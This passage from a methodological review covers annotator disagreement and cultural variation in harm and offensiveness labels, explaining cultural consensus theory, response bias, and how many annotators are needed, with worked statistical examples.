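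Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, come closer to testing this because they examined how ratings of the same item vary. They also corrected for chance differences between the averages of small groups. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in *D3CODE*, 2.6% in POPQUORN (Reddit comments rated for offensiveness) or 1.7% in DICES (conversations with chatbots). Pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

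### Which facts about an annotator predict a label?

Annotators clearly differ, so a team might hope to learn which of their characteristics matter and recruit accordingly. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) searched for such characteristics in four English datasets. They considered up to 5,264 possible effects, based on up to 19 facts about each annotator, more than 300 features of the texts, and combinations of the two. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the model, excluded zero.

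| Dataset | Annotators | Annotator characteristics that survived on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | None |
| POPQUORN | 262 | None |
| D3CODE, in two halves | 4,309 | Concern for protecting others, in both halves |
| CTDP, in three samples | 10,958 in the full dataset | Being fine with seeing the comment; wanting it removed |

The last row is of little use for recruitment, because recruiters learn whether annotators want a comment removed only after they have judged it. None of age, gender, education or country had an independent effect on judgments that held across datasets.

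An earlier analysis of POPQUORN did find demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they gave every annotator a personal baseline. Each annotator contributed about 50 ratings, so if one woman is unusually strict, a model without personal baselines treats her ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about women.

Some combinations survived. Older POPQUORN annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger annotators did. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the reverse was true among liberals. But when Maurer and colleagues split the *D3CODE* annotators into two similar groups that had rated the same comments, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Egyptians' distinctive reaction to abusive words appeared in only one group, although each would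 have contained about 110 Egyptians.

A failure to survive does not prove that an effect is zero. With thousands of candidates, the method is built to discard weak signals, and regional differences in *D3CODE* are real but weak. Wang and colleagues explain why such signals are more useful for describing groups than for predicting individuals. Suppose a model predicts the average judgment of $n$ annotators, and let $\sigma^2$ be the personal variation that no demographic fact explains. If people vary independently, even a model that knew every group's tendency exactly would have an expected squared error of

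$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

In the joke example, the personal variance is 0.24, so a prediction about one person has a typical error of 49 percentage points, more than twice the 20-point difference between the countries. For the average of three people, the typical error is 28 points, still larger than the difference. For 81 people, about the number who rated each DICES conversation, it is roughly five points, which is small enough to detect the difference.

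Wang and colleagues tested this with language models that predicted annotators' labels. Giving the models each annotator's demographic profile and instructions to reason about it barely changed their accuracy for individuals, from 58.7% to 58.8%, but reduced their squared error for the whole group of annotators from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of that improvement may be mechanical, because a model given only the text is likely to predict the same answer for everyone, and the average of identical answers can't match a divided group. On a coarser test that reduced each group's judgment to yes or no, the score rose only from 0.384 to 0.394.

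### A country's average and its members

Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. In the example, most people in country A find the joke harmful, but someone who therefore predicts that answer for every annotator from A will be wrong 40% of the time.

The fallacy can also make a relationship appear reversed. Suppose three annotators in one country score 2, 3 and 4 on a compassion questionnaire and rate a comment's offensiveness 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Three annotators in another country score 3, 4 and 5 and rate it 0, 1 and 2. Within each country, the more compassionate annotators gave higher ratings. But the second country has the higher average compassion (4 against 3) and the lower average rating (1 against 2), so the averages alone might suggest that compassion makes people tolerant of abuse.

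Davani and colleagues could check for this because their participants also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures six kinds of moral concern. Two of them partly accounted for the regional differences in ratings: Care, which means protecting others from emotional and physical harm, and Purity, which means avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation. The team then split each person's score into the country's average and the person's distance from it:

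$$\text{Care}_i = \text{Care}_c + \text{Care}_{i-c}$$

Participants rated comments 0.14 points higher for each point they scored above their national average for Care, and 0.05 points higher for each point above it for Purity. Care scores run from 1 to 5, so two people from the same country at opposite ends of the scale would be expected to differ by 0.56 points in their ratings. That is more than the 0.39-point difference between the strictest region and the most lenient ones.

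The national averages had no significant effect. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect, but it is very uncertain (p = 0.087) because it rests on only 21 countries. The individual effect is much better established, but that does not show it is larger, so Davani and colleagues' conclusion that people's own values matter more than the norms of their countries is too strong. The individual effect also does not hold everywhere. In the region containing China and Japan, people who scored higher on Care tended to give lower ratings, though the Chinese sample may be responsible for that.

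Grouping annotators by moral values doesn't produce groups with a common standard either. *D3CODE* grouped annotators with similar moral profiles into six clusters. The most cohesive cluster, whose members cared little about Purity, had an internal reliability of 0.18, higher than that of any region. But members of another cluster agreed less with each other (0.07) than with people outside it (0.10). A team that recruits three annotators with matching moral profiles therefore can't assume that they will apply the same norm.

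### On which harms do cultures agree?

Averages over thousands of comments can hide a few on which cultures disagree sharply. To look for these, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and more focused on survival or self-expression. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe.

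Their score starts from the votes. If $k$ of $n$ annotators in a group call an item unsafe, and every possible rate of "unsafe" was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability $H$ that most of the group would agree with them. The score for a group $q$ multiplies its own probability by the probabilities that each of the other groups would find the item safe:

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - H_r)$$

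One *D3CODE* comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. $H$ is 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so the score is 0.98, above the cut-off of 0.5.

By this measure, 11% to 14% of the items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive. Some of these results must be due to chance. If culture made no difference and people everywhere were evenly divided about an item, two groups of three annotators would still produce a score above 0.5 about 22% of the time, for instance when all three people in one group and only one in the other call the item unsafe. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduces this probability to 3%, but also reduces the share of culturally sensitive items in the actual data to about 3%.

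General strictness also causes false alarms by making a group appear to have a distinct norm. Of the 485 culturally sensitive items in *D3CODE*, 289 were rated unsafe only by annotators from countries with traditional values and an emphasis on survival. Those annotators rated comments 0.27 points higher on average than people from secular, self-expressive countries, so many of the 289 may be borderline comments that they rated unsafe only because they were stricter overall.

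The type of content makes a clearer difference. In *D3CODE*, annotators disagreed most about comments that mention groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. The standard deviation of the labels for each comment averaged 0.47 for these, 0.41 for comments chosen because they had divided earlier annotators, and 0.31 for comments with moral content. These figures are too small for five-point ratings, so *D3CODE* presumably reduced the answers to offensive or not. If so, 0.47 corresponds to a split of about two to one, and 0.31 to about eight to one.

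Some of these comments also divided the regions. One blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions did not. But each comment had only about four ratings per region, so each of these majorities may be just three or four people.

Agreement was highest on whether serious harms are harmful at all. One of the eight datasets contains severity ratings of 66 harmful topics from about 1,400 people in eight countries. Saakyan and colleagues elsewhere counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, and under that rule every topic was unsafe. They found differences only after raising the threshold, and even then only two topics were culturally sensitive. However, participants rated topics rather than posts, and people who agree that threats are harmful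 may still disagree about whether a particular joke is a threat.

None of these studies directly compares agreement on slurs, sexual content, politics and dangerous advice. The evidence on slurs suggests that people can interpret even explicit words differently. Besides the age difference in POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found signs in *D3CODE* that women react more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution. A team can't assume that agreement is the same for all the harms in its guidelines, so it should calculate agreement for each kind separately.

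### What three people from one country can show

If three annotators come from country A, where 60% of people find a joke harmful, there is a 35% chance that at least two of them will say it is not. The majority vote then gives the wrong label for the country, although nobody made a mistake. If three more annotators come from country B, where 40% of people find the joke harmful, the two majority votes will show the real difference, with "harmful" in A and "not harmful" in B, only 42% of the time. The labels will be the same in 46% of cases and reversed in the remaining 12%.

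Labelling more items doesn't make up for having few annotators, because a strict annotator is strict throughout. After accounting for cultural zone, the general strictness of *D3CODE* annotators has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. The average strictness of three randomly chosen people will typically differ from that of their culture by $0.64/\sqrt{3} = 0.37$ points, even if they label thousands of comments. That error is almost as large as the gap between the strictest and most lenient regions. If three Ghanaians give higher ratings than three Australians, the difference may be due only to which individuals were recruited.

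These calculations assume that annotators report their own reactions, as the participants in *D3CODE* did. Personal strictness should matter less when annotators report their community's norm instead, but how much less is unknown because *D3CODE* did not collect such reports.

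## How does cultural consensus theory find answers from agreement alone?

When three annotators give different reports of what most people in their town would call harmful, the team would like to rely on whoever knows the town best. It can't check their reports against an answer key, because the correct answers are the norms it is trying to find. Anthropologists face the same problem when they ask people about their customs without knowing the right answers or whom to trust. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced the first model in cultural consensus theory. The model uses the pattern of agreement among the people who answered to estimate both the right answers and how much each person knows.

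### Why agreement can reveal knowledge

If tennis players and people who have never played take the same quiz about tennis, the players will agree with each other more, because they know many of the answers while the others' guesses vary. The anthropologist Boster saw something similar when he led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the variety of each manioc plant. When he repeated the test, those who agreed most with everyone else were also the most consistent with their own earlier answers, which suggests that they knew the plants rather than guessed.

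Romney and colleagues turn this idea into equations with three assumptions. The first, common truth, is that each item has one correct answer for all annotators. These answers form the answer key. The second, local independence, is that once the key is fixed, one annotator's errors don't help predict another's. The third is that each annotator has the same competence on every item. Competence, written $D_i$ for annotator $i$, is the probability that the annotator knows the answer in the key rather than guessing.

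The basic version also assumes that annotators who don't know the answer guess without response bias, picking each of the $L$ possible answers equally often.

### From matches to competence

An annotator can be right by knowing the answer or by guessing it, so the probability of a correct answer is

$$D_i + \frac{1-D_i}{L}.$$

With a competence of 0.6 and a yes-or-no question, that is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Nobody can observe this number without the key, but anyone can count how often two annotators give the same answer. They can match in four ways:

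| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | $D_iD_j$ |
| $i$ knows it and $j$ guesses it | $D_i(1-D_j)/L$ |
| $j$ knows it and $i$ guesses it | $D_j(1-D_i)/L$ |
| Neither knows it and both make the same guess | $(1-D_i)(1-D_j)/L$ |

Adding the four rows gives the probability of a match:

$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}.$$

The answer key has dropped out, and only the two competences remain. If $M_{ij}$ is the share of items on which the two annotators actually matched, then rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the product of their competences:

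$$D_iD_j \approx \frac{L\,M_{ij}-1}{L-1} = M^*_{ij}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, the corrected match $M^*_{ij}$ is $2M_{ij}-1$, which is the same correction for chance as in the *AfriHate* version of kappa.

One pair of annotators yields one equation with two unknowns, so it can't show which of them knows more. Three annotators yield three equations with three unknowns. Suppose A and B match on 78% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 64%. The corrected matches are 0.56, 0.32 and 0.28, and

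$$D_A = \sqrt{\frac{M^*_{AB}\,M^*_{AC}}{M^*_{BC}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.32}{0.28}} = 0.8.$$

Dividing 0.56 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C. Three annotators are therefore just enough to solve the equations, but no equation is left to check whether the model's assumptions hold.

Four annotators form six pairs, so there are six equations for four competences. Because of chance variation, no set of competences will satisfy all six exactly. Romney and colleagues choose the values that minimize the squared differences between the observed and predicted $M^*_{ij}$. Statisticians call this a one-factor analysis because it explains all the agreement with a single number per annotator. If a second pattern of agreement is nearly as strong as the first, one number is not enough, and at least one assumption has failed. The eigenvalue ratio measures this as the size of the strongest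 pattern divided by that of the next.

### Four students and forty questions

To see whether the model works with very few people, Romney and colleagues took four students who had answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They deliberately chose two who knew a lot and two who knew little. Here the four are called P, Q, R and S. For each pair, the last column of the table gives the product of the competences that the model estimated for the two students. If the fit were perfect, this column would equal the one before it.

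| Pair | Matches out of 40 | Share | Corrected match | Product of estimated competences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 27 | 0.675 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| P and R | 25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| P and S | 22 | 0.550 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Q and R | 34 | 0.850 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Q and S | 21 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| R and S | 23 | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Q and R stand out because they agree with each other on 34 questions. S matches everyone only slightly more often than a coin would. The estimates reflect this, and they come fairly close to the competences calculated from the students' real scores:

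| Student | Competence estimated from these four | From the real scores | Effect of one answer on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.37 | 0.35 | × 2.2 |
| Q | 0.91 | 0.80 | × 21 |
| R | 0.77 | 0.80 | × 7.5 |
| S | 0.13 | 0.25 | × 1.3 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. With two possible answers, a student is right with probability $(1+D_i)/2$ and wrong with probability $(1-D_i)/2$. An answer of "true" therefore multiplies the odds that the statement is true by $(1+D_i)/(1-D_i)$, and an answer of "false" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so the method is a weighted vote in which student $i$'s answer has weight $\ln[(1+D_i)/(1-D_i)]$.

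Suppose Q and R answer "true" while P and S answer "false". A majority vote is stuck at two against two. Starting from even odds, the consensus model calculates

$$\frac{21 \times 7.5}{2.2 \times 1.3} \approx 57,$$

or 0.983 as a probability (using unrounded competences). The answer goes to the two students who know more. Other combinations are less decisive:

| Who answered "true" | Probability that "true" is correct | Questions with this pattern | Wrong results |
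|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.998 | 8 | 0 |
| Q and R | 0.983 | 6 | 1 |
| P and Q | 0.823 | 3 | 2 |
| P and R | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| P, R and S | 0.5001 | 0 | – |

In the last row Q alone almost exactly cancels the other three. If Q's estimated competence were slightly higher, one student would outvote three.

The method classified 37 of the 40 questions correctly, which is impressive with only four students, two of whom knew little. Most of those correct answers could have come from a simple majority vote. At least three students agreed on 30 questions, and both the majority and the model were right on all of them. The model added to the majority vote only on the ten ties, where it got seven right. Coin tosses would get at least seven right about 17% of the time.

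The probabilities also seem too extreme. They imply about one error among the ten ties, but there were three. One likely reason is that the calculation treats the estimated competences as exact. Q's estimated competence was 0.91, but Q's real score corresponds to 0.80. Using the competences from the real scores lowers the probability for the pattern in which P and Q answer "true" from 0.82 to 0.55. Later Bayesian versions of the model account for uncertainty in the competences.

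Starting with even odds that each statement was true suited the quiz, because 19 statements were true and 21 were false. A team labelling harm would instead have to start with the base rate of harm among its own items.

### Checking the estimates against a known key

The four were among 41 students whom Romney and colleagues recruited in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. The questions covered topics such as capital cities, inventors and film actors, so the researchers could compare the model's results with the facts.

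The first estimate of each student's competence came from how well answers matched across all 820 pairs of students, without using the key. The second came from scoring the answers against the key and correcting for guessing. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93, though those made without the key were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 against 0.49. The strongest pattern of agreement had an eigenvalue of 13.95, about five times the 2.71 of the second strongest, so a single key accounted for the agreement reasonably well.

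The model also got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most students answered "true", and the model could not detect the error. Romney and colleagues concede that nothing can fully guard against such errors.

Two university exams gave similar results. The competences estimated with and without the answer key had a correlation of 0.978 in a final with 60 students and five options per question, and 0.89 in a midterm with 35 students and four options. In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) also simulated pools of ten annotators who answered 50 questions, with true competences between 0.5 and 0.9. The average estimates were within 0.02 of the true values. Individual estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.15 for the least competent annotators, but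 it would have been 0.12 even with the key.

Pools of four are less dependable. Batchelder and Romney divided 40 of the 41 students at random into ten groups of four. They tested the original method, which compares students in pairs, against a slower one that considers all four answers to a question together. In seven groups both methods produced the same answer key, and in two they differed on only a few close calls. In the remaining group they disagreed on nine of the 40 questions, because they estimated quite different competences for the same four students. That group's agreement also lacked one clearly dominant pattern, so the check would have given a warning. The comparison doesn't measure how many answers either method got right.

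None of this evidence comes from harm labels. The quiz and exam questions had correct answers before anyone took the test, and the students had no reason to report anything else. Romney and colleagues also applied the model to beliefs about disease in Guatemala, but they had no answer key there, so they couldn't check the results in the same way.

### The informal version for rating scales

Counting matches is too crude when annotators rate severity from 0 to 4, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4. The informal version of the model therefore replaces matches with correlations between annotators' ratings. If each annotator's ratings reflect one shared set of ratings plus independent errors, the correlation between two annotators is the product of their correlations with the shared set.

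Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between A and B, 0.45 between A and C, and 0.40 between B and C. The formula for three annotators then gives A a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.45}{0.40}} = 0.9$$

with the shared ratings, and gives B and C 0.8 and 0.5. These numbers play the part of competence, but they are no longer probabilities of knowing an answer. The analyst converts each annotator's ratings into distances from that person's own average, measured in that person's own standard deviations, and takes a weighted average for each item. One common formula weights annotators by $r/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation with the shared ratings. A would then have 62% of the weight, B 29% and C 9%.

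Correlations ignore how strict people are. If A rates four posts 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is 1. Ignoring strictness helps when it is merely personal, as much of it seemed to be in *D3CODE*. But a filter needs a threshold for "harmful". If posts rated 2 or higher count as harmful, A flags two of the four and B flags three, and the informal model can't determine which number is right for the community. It only ranks posts by severity, so the team has to find the threshold in some other way.

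There are also formal models for continuous ratings, which estimate response bias and item difficulty along with the consensus and each person's knowledge (*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, 2023).

### Annotators who confer or share a guide

Annotation teams often break local independence on purpose. *ALTO* and *AfriGuard*, for example, had annotators discuss or review their answers. This can improve labels, but it also makes answers match for reasons unrelated to what each person knows.

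Suppose A, B and C each have a competence of 0.6, so each is right 80% of the time. A and B talk while C works alone, so A and B match on 90% of items instead of the expected 68%, although neither becomes more accurate. The corrected matches are 0.80 for A and B and 0.36 for each of the other pairs. Solving the equations gives an estimated competence of 0.89 for both A and B, but only 0.40 for C.

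If A and B call an item harmful and C does not, the model gives a probability of harm above 99%, starting from even odds. The correct figure is 56%, because when A and B are wrong they are usually wrong together, so their two votes provide little more evidence than one. With three annotators, the model's fit does not reveal this error, because the three competences fit the three equations perfectly. A team using the model should therefore fit it to the answers annotators gave before any discussion.

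If annotators are trained on guidelines that contain a mistake, everyone who follows them will make it, and the model will count their agreement as knowledge. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a consensus model would presumably have estimated much higher competence for the group with detailed guidelines, although its members didn't understand any community better. When the goal is to recover a local norm, training should explain how to use the labelling form and what the question means, without examples that give away the answers.

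### Several kinds of harm in one batch

The third assumption is that each annotator is equally competent on every item, so an annotator would have to know as much about ethnic slurs as about sexual harassment. Harm datasets often contain both, and people may know one much better than the other.

Suppose A has a competence of 0.9 on ethnic slurs and 0.3 on sexual harassment, B has the reverse, and C has 0.6 on both. Half of the items are of each kind. When the team analyses both kinds of item together, A and B match less often than they would if each had a competence of 0.6 on both, because each guesses on most of the items that the other knows. The model therefore estimates a competence of 0.52 for A and B and 0.69 for C. If A then calls an ethnic slur harmful and the others do not, the model puts the probability of harm at 15%. With the correct competences for slurs, it would be 72%.

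In simulations, Romney and colleagues found the results little affected even by fairly large differences in how hard the questions were. But they warn that a few questions may differ so much from the rest that the inferred answers to them are wrong, and that they know of no way to prove that a particular item belongs with the others. Batchelder and Romney propose an extension that gives item $k$ its own easiness $e_k$:

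$$D_{ik} = \frac{D_i\,e_k}{1-D_i+D_i\,e_k}.$$

An annotator whose competence is 0.6 on an ordinary item, where $e_k = 1$, has a competence of only 0.27 on a hard item where $e_k = 0.25$. This adjustment doesn't solve the problem of A and B, because under the formula, someone who knows more than a colleague about one item knows more about all of them. The formula can therefore describe hard items but not specialists. Fitting the model separately to each kind of harm would solve the problem but leave fewer items for each estimate.

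### A habit of answering "harmful" when unsure

An annotator who worries about letting abuse through may answer "harmful" whenever in doubt, but the basic model assumes that annotators who are guessing choose "harmful" only half the time. If several annotators share this habit, their answers will often match even when none of them knows the right answer.

In the table, two equally competent annotators answer "harmful" 90% of the time when unsure, and half of the items really are harmful. The last column is the competence that their corrected matches imply.

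| True competence of both | Share of items on which they match | Estimated competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 0.82 |

Two people who know nothing about the norm appear as competent as two who know the answers to 80% of the items. A habit of answering "not harmful" has the same effect when almost everything is harmless.

Batchelder and Romney offer a way round this. They describe response bias with a number $g_i$, the probability that annotator $i$ answers "yes" when guessing. An annotator then says "harmful" with probability $D_i + (1-D_i)g_i$ if the item is harmful and $(1-D_i)g_i$ if it is not. Instead of counting matches, they calculate the covariance of two annotators' answers, which is the share of items that both call harmful minus the share expected if their answers were unrelated. Its expected value is

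$$\pi(1-\pi)\,D_iD_j,$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The biases have dropped out. The two ignorant annotators both say "harmful" on 81% of items, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9, so their covariance is zero and so is the estimated product of their competences.

But the covariance method needs the base rate. If 29% of items are harmful and the team assumes half are, a competence of 0.8 is estimated as 0.73, which is tolerable. In a random sample of tweets with 0.29% harmful, the same assumption would lower the estimate to 0.09. The ranking of the annotators stays the same, so the team could still tell who knows most.

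Knowing an annotator's bias also changes how much weight each answer gets, because an answer that goes against the bias is stronger evidence than one that follows it. If an annotator has a competence of 0.6 and no bias, an answer of "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by 4, and "not harmful" divides them by 4. If 90% of the same person's guesses are "harmful", an answer of "harmful" multiplies the odds by only 2.7, while "not harmful" divides them by 16.

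Competent annotators guess less often, so bias distorts their results less. Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, simulated 1,200 datasets and found the model's estimates robust even with biased raters. They also tested the model on elbow X-rays, checking the diagnoses against later medical records, and found them accurate when the raters were highly competent. The last row of the table is consistent with that finding. A team working on harm can't assume its results will be as accurate, because it doesn't yet know how competent its annotators are.

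Some strictness is part of a community's harm norm rather than bias. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) treats labelling as a signal detection problem, in which harmless and harmful posts overlap on a scale of apparent toxicity and the annotator has to choose a threshold for calling a post harmful. Where people set that threshold depends partly on their culture. A low threshold is a personal habit if only one annotator sets it out of caution, but if everyone in the community does, correcting for it would remove part of the norm the team wanted to measure.

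### From agreement to knowledge

The model infers knowledge from agreement by assuming that people agree more than chance would predict only because they know the answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* observes that juries, online ratings and community moderation of content rely on a similar link between consensus and truth. The link fails if people can agree for other reasons, such as talking to each other or sharing a habit.

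Batchelder and Romney show that, without a further restriction, even perfect data fit an answer key and its exact opposite equally well. If everyone had confused the "harmful" and "not harmful" buttons, every pair of annotators would agree just as often. The model rules out the reversed key only by assuming that most annotators do better than chance.

People can also agree because they all rely on the same cue. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, cites a study by Boster and Weller in which Americans sorted foods into "hot" and "cold". In some cultures these words belong to a traditional theory of health. The Americans did not hold that theory, but they agreed with each other as much as people who did, apparently because they went by spiciness and serving temperature. A researcher who looked only at the agreement might have concluded that Americans hold the traditional theory.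 Similarly, three annotators who don't know how a town regards a certain kind of joke may all flag the jokes that contain swear words. The model will still produce a key, but the key will show which jokes contain swear words, not how the town regards them.

Aunger tested the method on the food taboos of 450 people in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. He ran the analysis on different subsets of the people and questions, and got significantly different answer keys. Random samples of various sizes from a single ethnic group produced keys that differed nearly as much as those of different ethnic groups. An individual's competence also depended on who else was in the sample. Aunger concludes that neither the keys nor the competences can be trusted. That goes too far, since he admits that some of his procedures, such as recoding answers in several ways, were irregular by the standards of the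 field. The results may also have varied simply because samples differ. But his objection still matters for small pools, because when a community has only three annotators, nobody can draw another sample to see whether the key changes.

In Aunger's data, high competence was not associated with more schooling, higher intelligence or a recognised role as a keeper of tradition. A competence score measures only how closely a person's answers match the group's shared pattern. Aunger notes that some people look like experts even in word-association tests, which have no correct answers, because they give the most common associations.

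For trivia, this gap between common answers and correct ones produced the error about *Spartacus*. But a community's harm norms depend partly on what its members believe. If nearly everyone in a town regards a phrase as an insult, they can't all be mistaken about it in the way that students can be mistaken about a film. Three annotators can still be mistaken, because the rest of the town may not share their view. In the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues, Independents and Republicans apparently shared a mistaken picture of Democrats, and a consensus model would have counted that picture as knowledge.

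Even a correct answer key would only describe what the group believes. Aunger quotes the anthropologist Keesing, who wrote that shared values may "sustain the interests of some and work against the interests of others." If most people in a town think mocking a minority is harmless, the model will assign low competence to an annotator from that minority who answers from experience, and will then give less weight to that person's answers on every other item too.

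## How many annotators and items are enough?

Four students were enough to recover 37 of 40 quiz answers, although two of them knew little. Whether four annotators would be enough for harm labels depends on how well they know the norm, how many of the items are harmful, and how certain the team wants to be about each label.

### The 1986 table

Romney and colleagues calculated the minimum number of annotators needed for yes-or-no questions. The team chooses a confidence level, such as 0.99, and labels an item only if the posterior probability reaches that level. The table shows how many annotators it takes to label at least 95% of items correctly.

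| Confidence required | Competence 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 29 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

An annotator with a competence of 0.5 is right 75% of the time, so each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 3. A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Starting from even odds, a lead of four votes gives only 81 to 1, so one answer must lead by five. It takes 23 annotators for the right answer to have that lead on 95% of items. With a competence of 0.7, each answer changes the odds by a factor of 5.7, so a lead of three is enough, and nine annotators will produce it on 95% of items.

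To label 80% of its items at 0.99 confidence, a team needs 15 annotators if their competence is 0.5 and five if it is 0.7. To label 99% of the items at the same confidence, it needs well over 30 annotators at a competence of 0.5 and 13 at 0.7.

Romney and colleagues call these numbers minimal and "a rough guide". Adding an annotator can reduce the share of items labelled. At a competence of 0.7, seven annotators can label 93% of items with 0.99 confidence, but eight can label only 89%. The majority needs a lead of at least three votes to reach that confidence, and with eight annotators the lead is always an even number, so it has to be at least four.

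The table is also based on the assumptions that the consensus model holds, that harmful and harmless items are equally common, and that the team knows how competent its annotators are. A further assumption, that all annotators are equally competent, matters less because a mixed pool with the same average competence never needs more people.

Average competence varies a lot between topics. It was 0.54 in the general knowledge quiz and 0.82 when 24 Guatemalans said which diseases were contagious. *AfriHate* allows a rough estimate for harm labels. Its version of kappa corrects for chance as the consensus model does, so it should be close to the square of the average competence. Kappas of 0.46 to 0.81 would then imply competences of 0.68 to 0.90, and a yes-or-no question would need between four and nine annotators. But the annotators were trained together, and a shared habit of choosing the most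 common class would also raise their agreement, so the true competences may be lower.

### Three annotators and two base rates

Suppose a pool has three annotators, each with a competence of 0.5. The table gives the probability that an item is harmful after all three have answered.

| Votes for "harmful" | If half of the items are harmful | If 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.964 | 0.75 |
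| Two | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| None | 0.036 | 0.004 |

Three matching answers multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In a two-to-one split, two of the answers cancel and the odds change only by a factor of 3. If 10% of items are harmful, the odds that an item is harmful start at 1 to 9. Three "harmful" answers raise them to 3 to 1, but two "harmful" answers and one "harmless" raise them only to 1 to 3, so the item is still probably harmless.

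Suppose 100 items in a collection of 1,000 are harmful. A majority vote among the three annotators would label about 225 items "harmful", but only 84 of those would actually be harmful. The vote would make about 156 mistakes in all, compared with 100 if every item were labelled harmless. If the team labelled an item "harmful" only when all three annotators said so, it would make about 72 mistakes, but 58 of those would be missed harmful items. Which rule is better depends on whether missing a threat is worse than wrongly deleting a joke.

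The base rate also changes how many annotators the team needs. With 10% of items harmful, "harmful" must lead by seven votes to reach 0.99, which takes 29 annotators instead of 23. A harmless item needs a lead of only three, so 17 are enough.

Three annotators cannot reach 0.99 at this level of competence, because that requires a lead of five. If they were unanimous, they could reach it from even odds with a competence of about 0.65 each, or from a 10% base rate with about 0.81 each.

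### Averaging ratings with the Spearman–Brown formula

Severity ratings need a different calculation, because the team wants a position on a scale and not a yes or no. Susan Weller's 2007 guide to consensus analysis uses the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists devised to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Here annotators take the place of questions. If the average correlation between two annotators is $r$, the reliability of the average of $N$ annotators is

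$$R_N = \frac{N\,r}{1+(N-1)\,r}.$$

$R_N$ is the expected correlation between this average and the average of another $N$ people from the same community. Its square root is the expected correlation between this average and the shared ratings. The average improves as $N$ grows because averaging keeps the part of the ratings that annotators share and partly cancels their independent errors.

If $r$ is 0.25, a single annotator's ratings correlate at $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with the shared ratings. For three annotators, $R_3 = 0.75/1.5 = 0.5$, so their average correlates with them at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

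| Average correlation between two annotators | Correlation of three annotators' average with the shared ratings | Annotators needed for 0.90 | Annotators needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 13 | 28 |
| 0.36 | 0.79 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.49 | 0.86 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.64 | 0.92 | 3 | 6 |

This approach gives everyone equal weight, so the team doesn't have to estimate who knows most. It also works for personal reactions, where the "shared ratings" are the average of the whole population. The reliability within regions in *D3CODE* is about 0.12. If that is treated as an average correlation, which is only roughly right, the average of three people's ratings would have a correlation of 0.54 with their region's average, and it would take 68 people to reach 0.95.

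Like the consensus model, the formula counts a mistake that all the annotators share as part of the truth.

### How chance produces experts

Competence estimates come from counting matches, and a count over a few dozen items is unreliable. Two annotators with a competence of 0.5 have a true corrected match of 0.25, which means that they should match on 62.5% of items. With 40 items, the standard error of the corrected match is

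$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{40}} \approx 0.15.$$

The estimate will often fall anywhere between 0.10 and 0.40.

Suppose A, B and C all have a competence of 0.5 and label 40 items. A and B match on 28, A and C on 25, and B and C on 23. The corrected matches are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, all within one standard error of their true value. Solving the three equations gives estimated competences of 0.82 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.31 for C. A's answer then counts for more than the other two combined, so the model's labels would always match A's. They would be right 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority vote.

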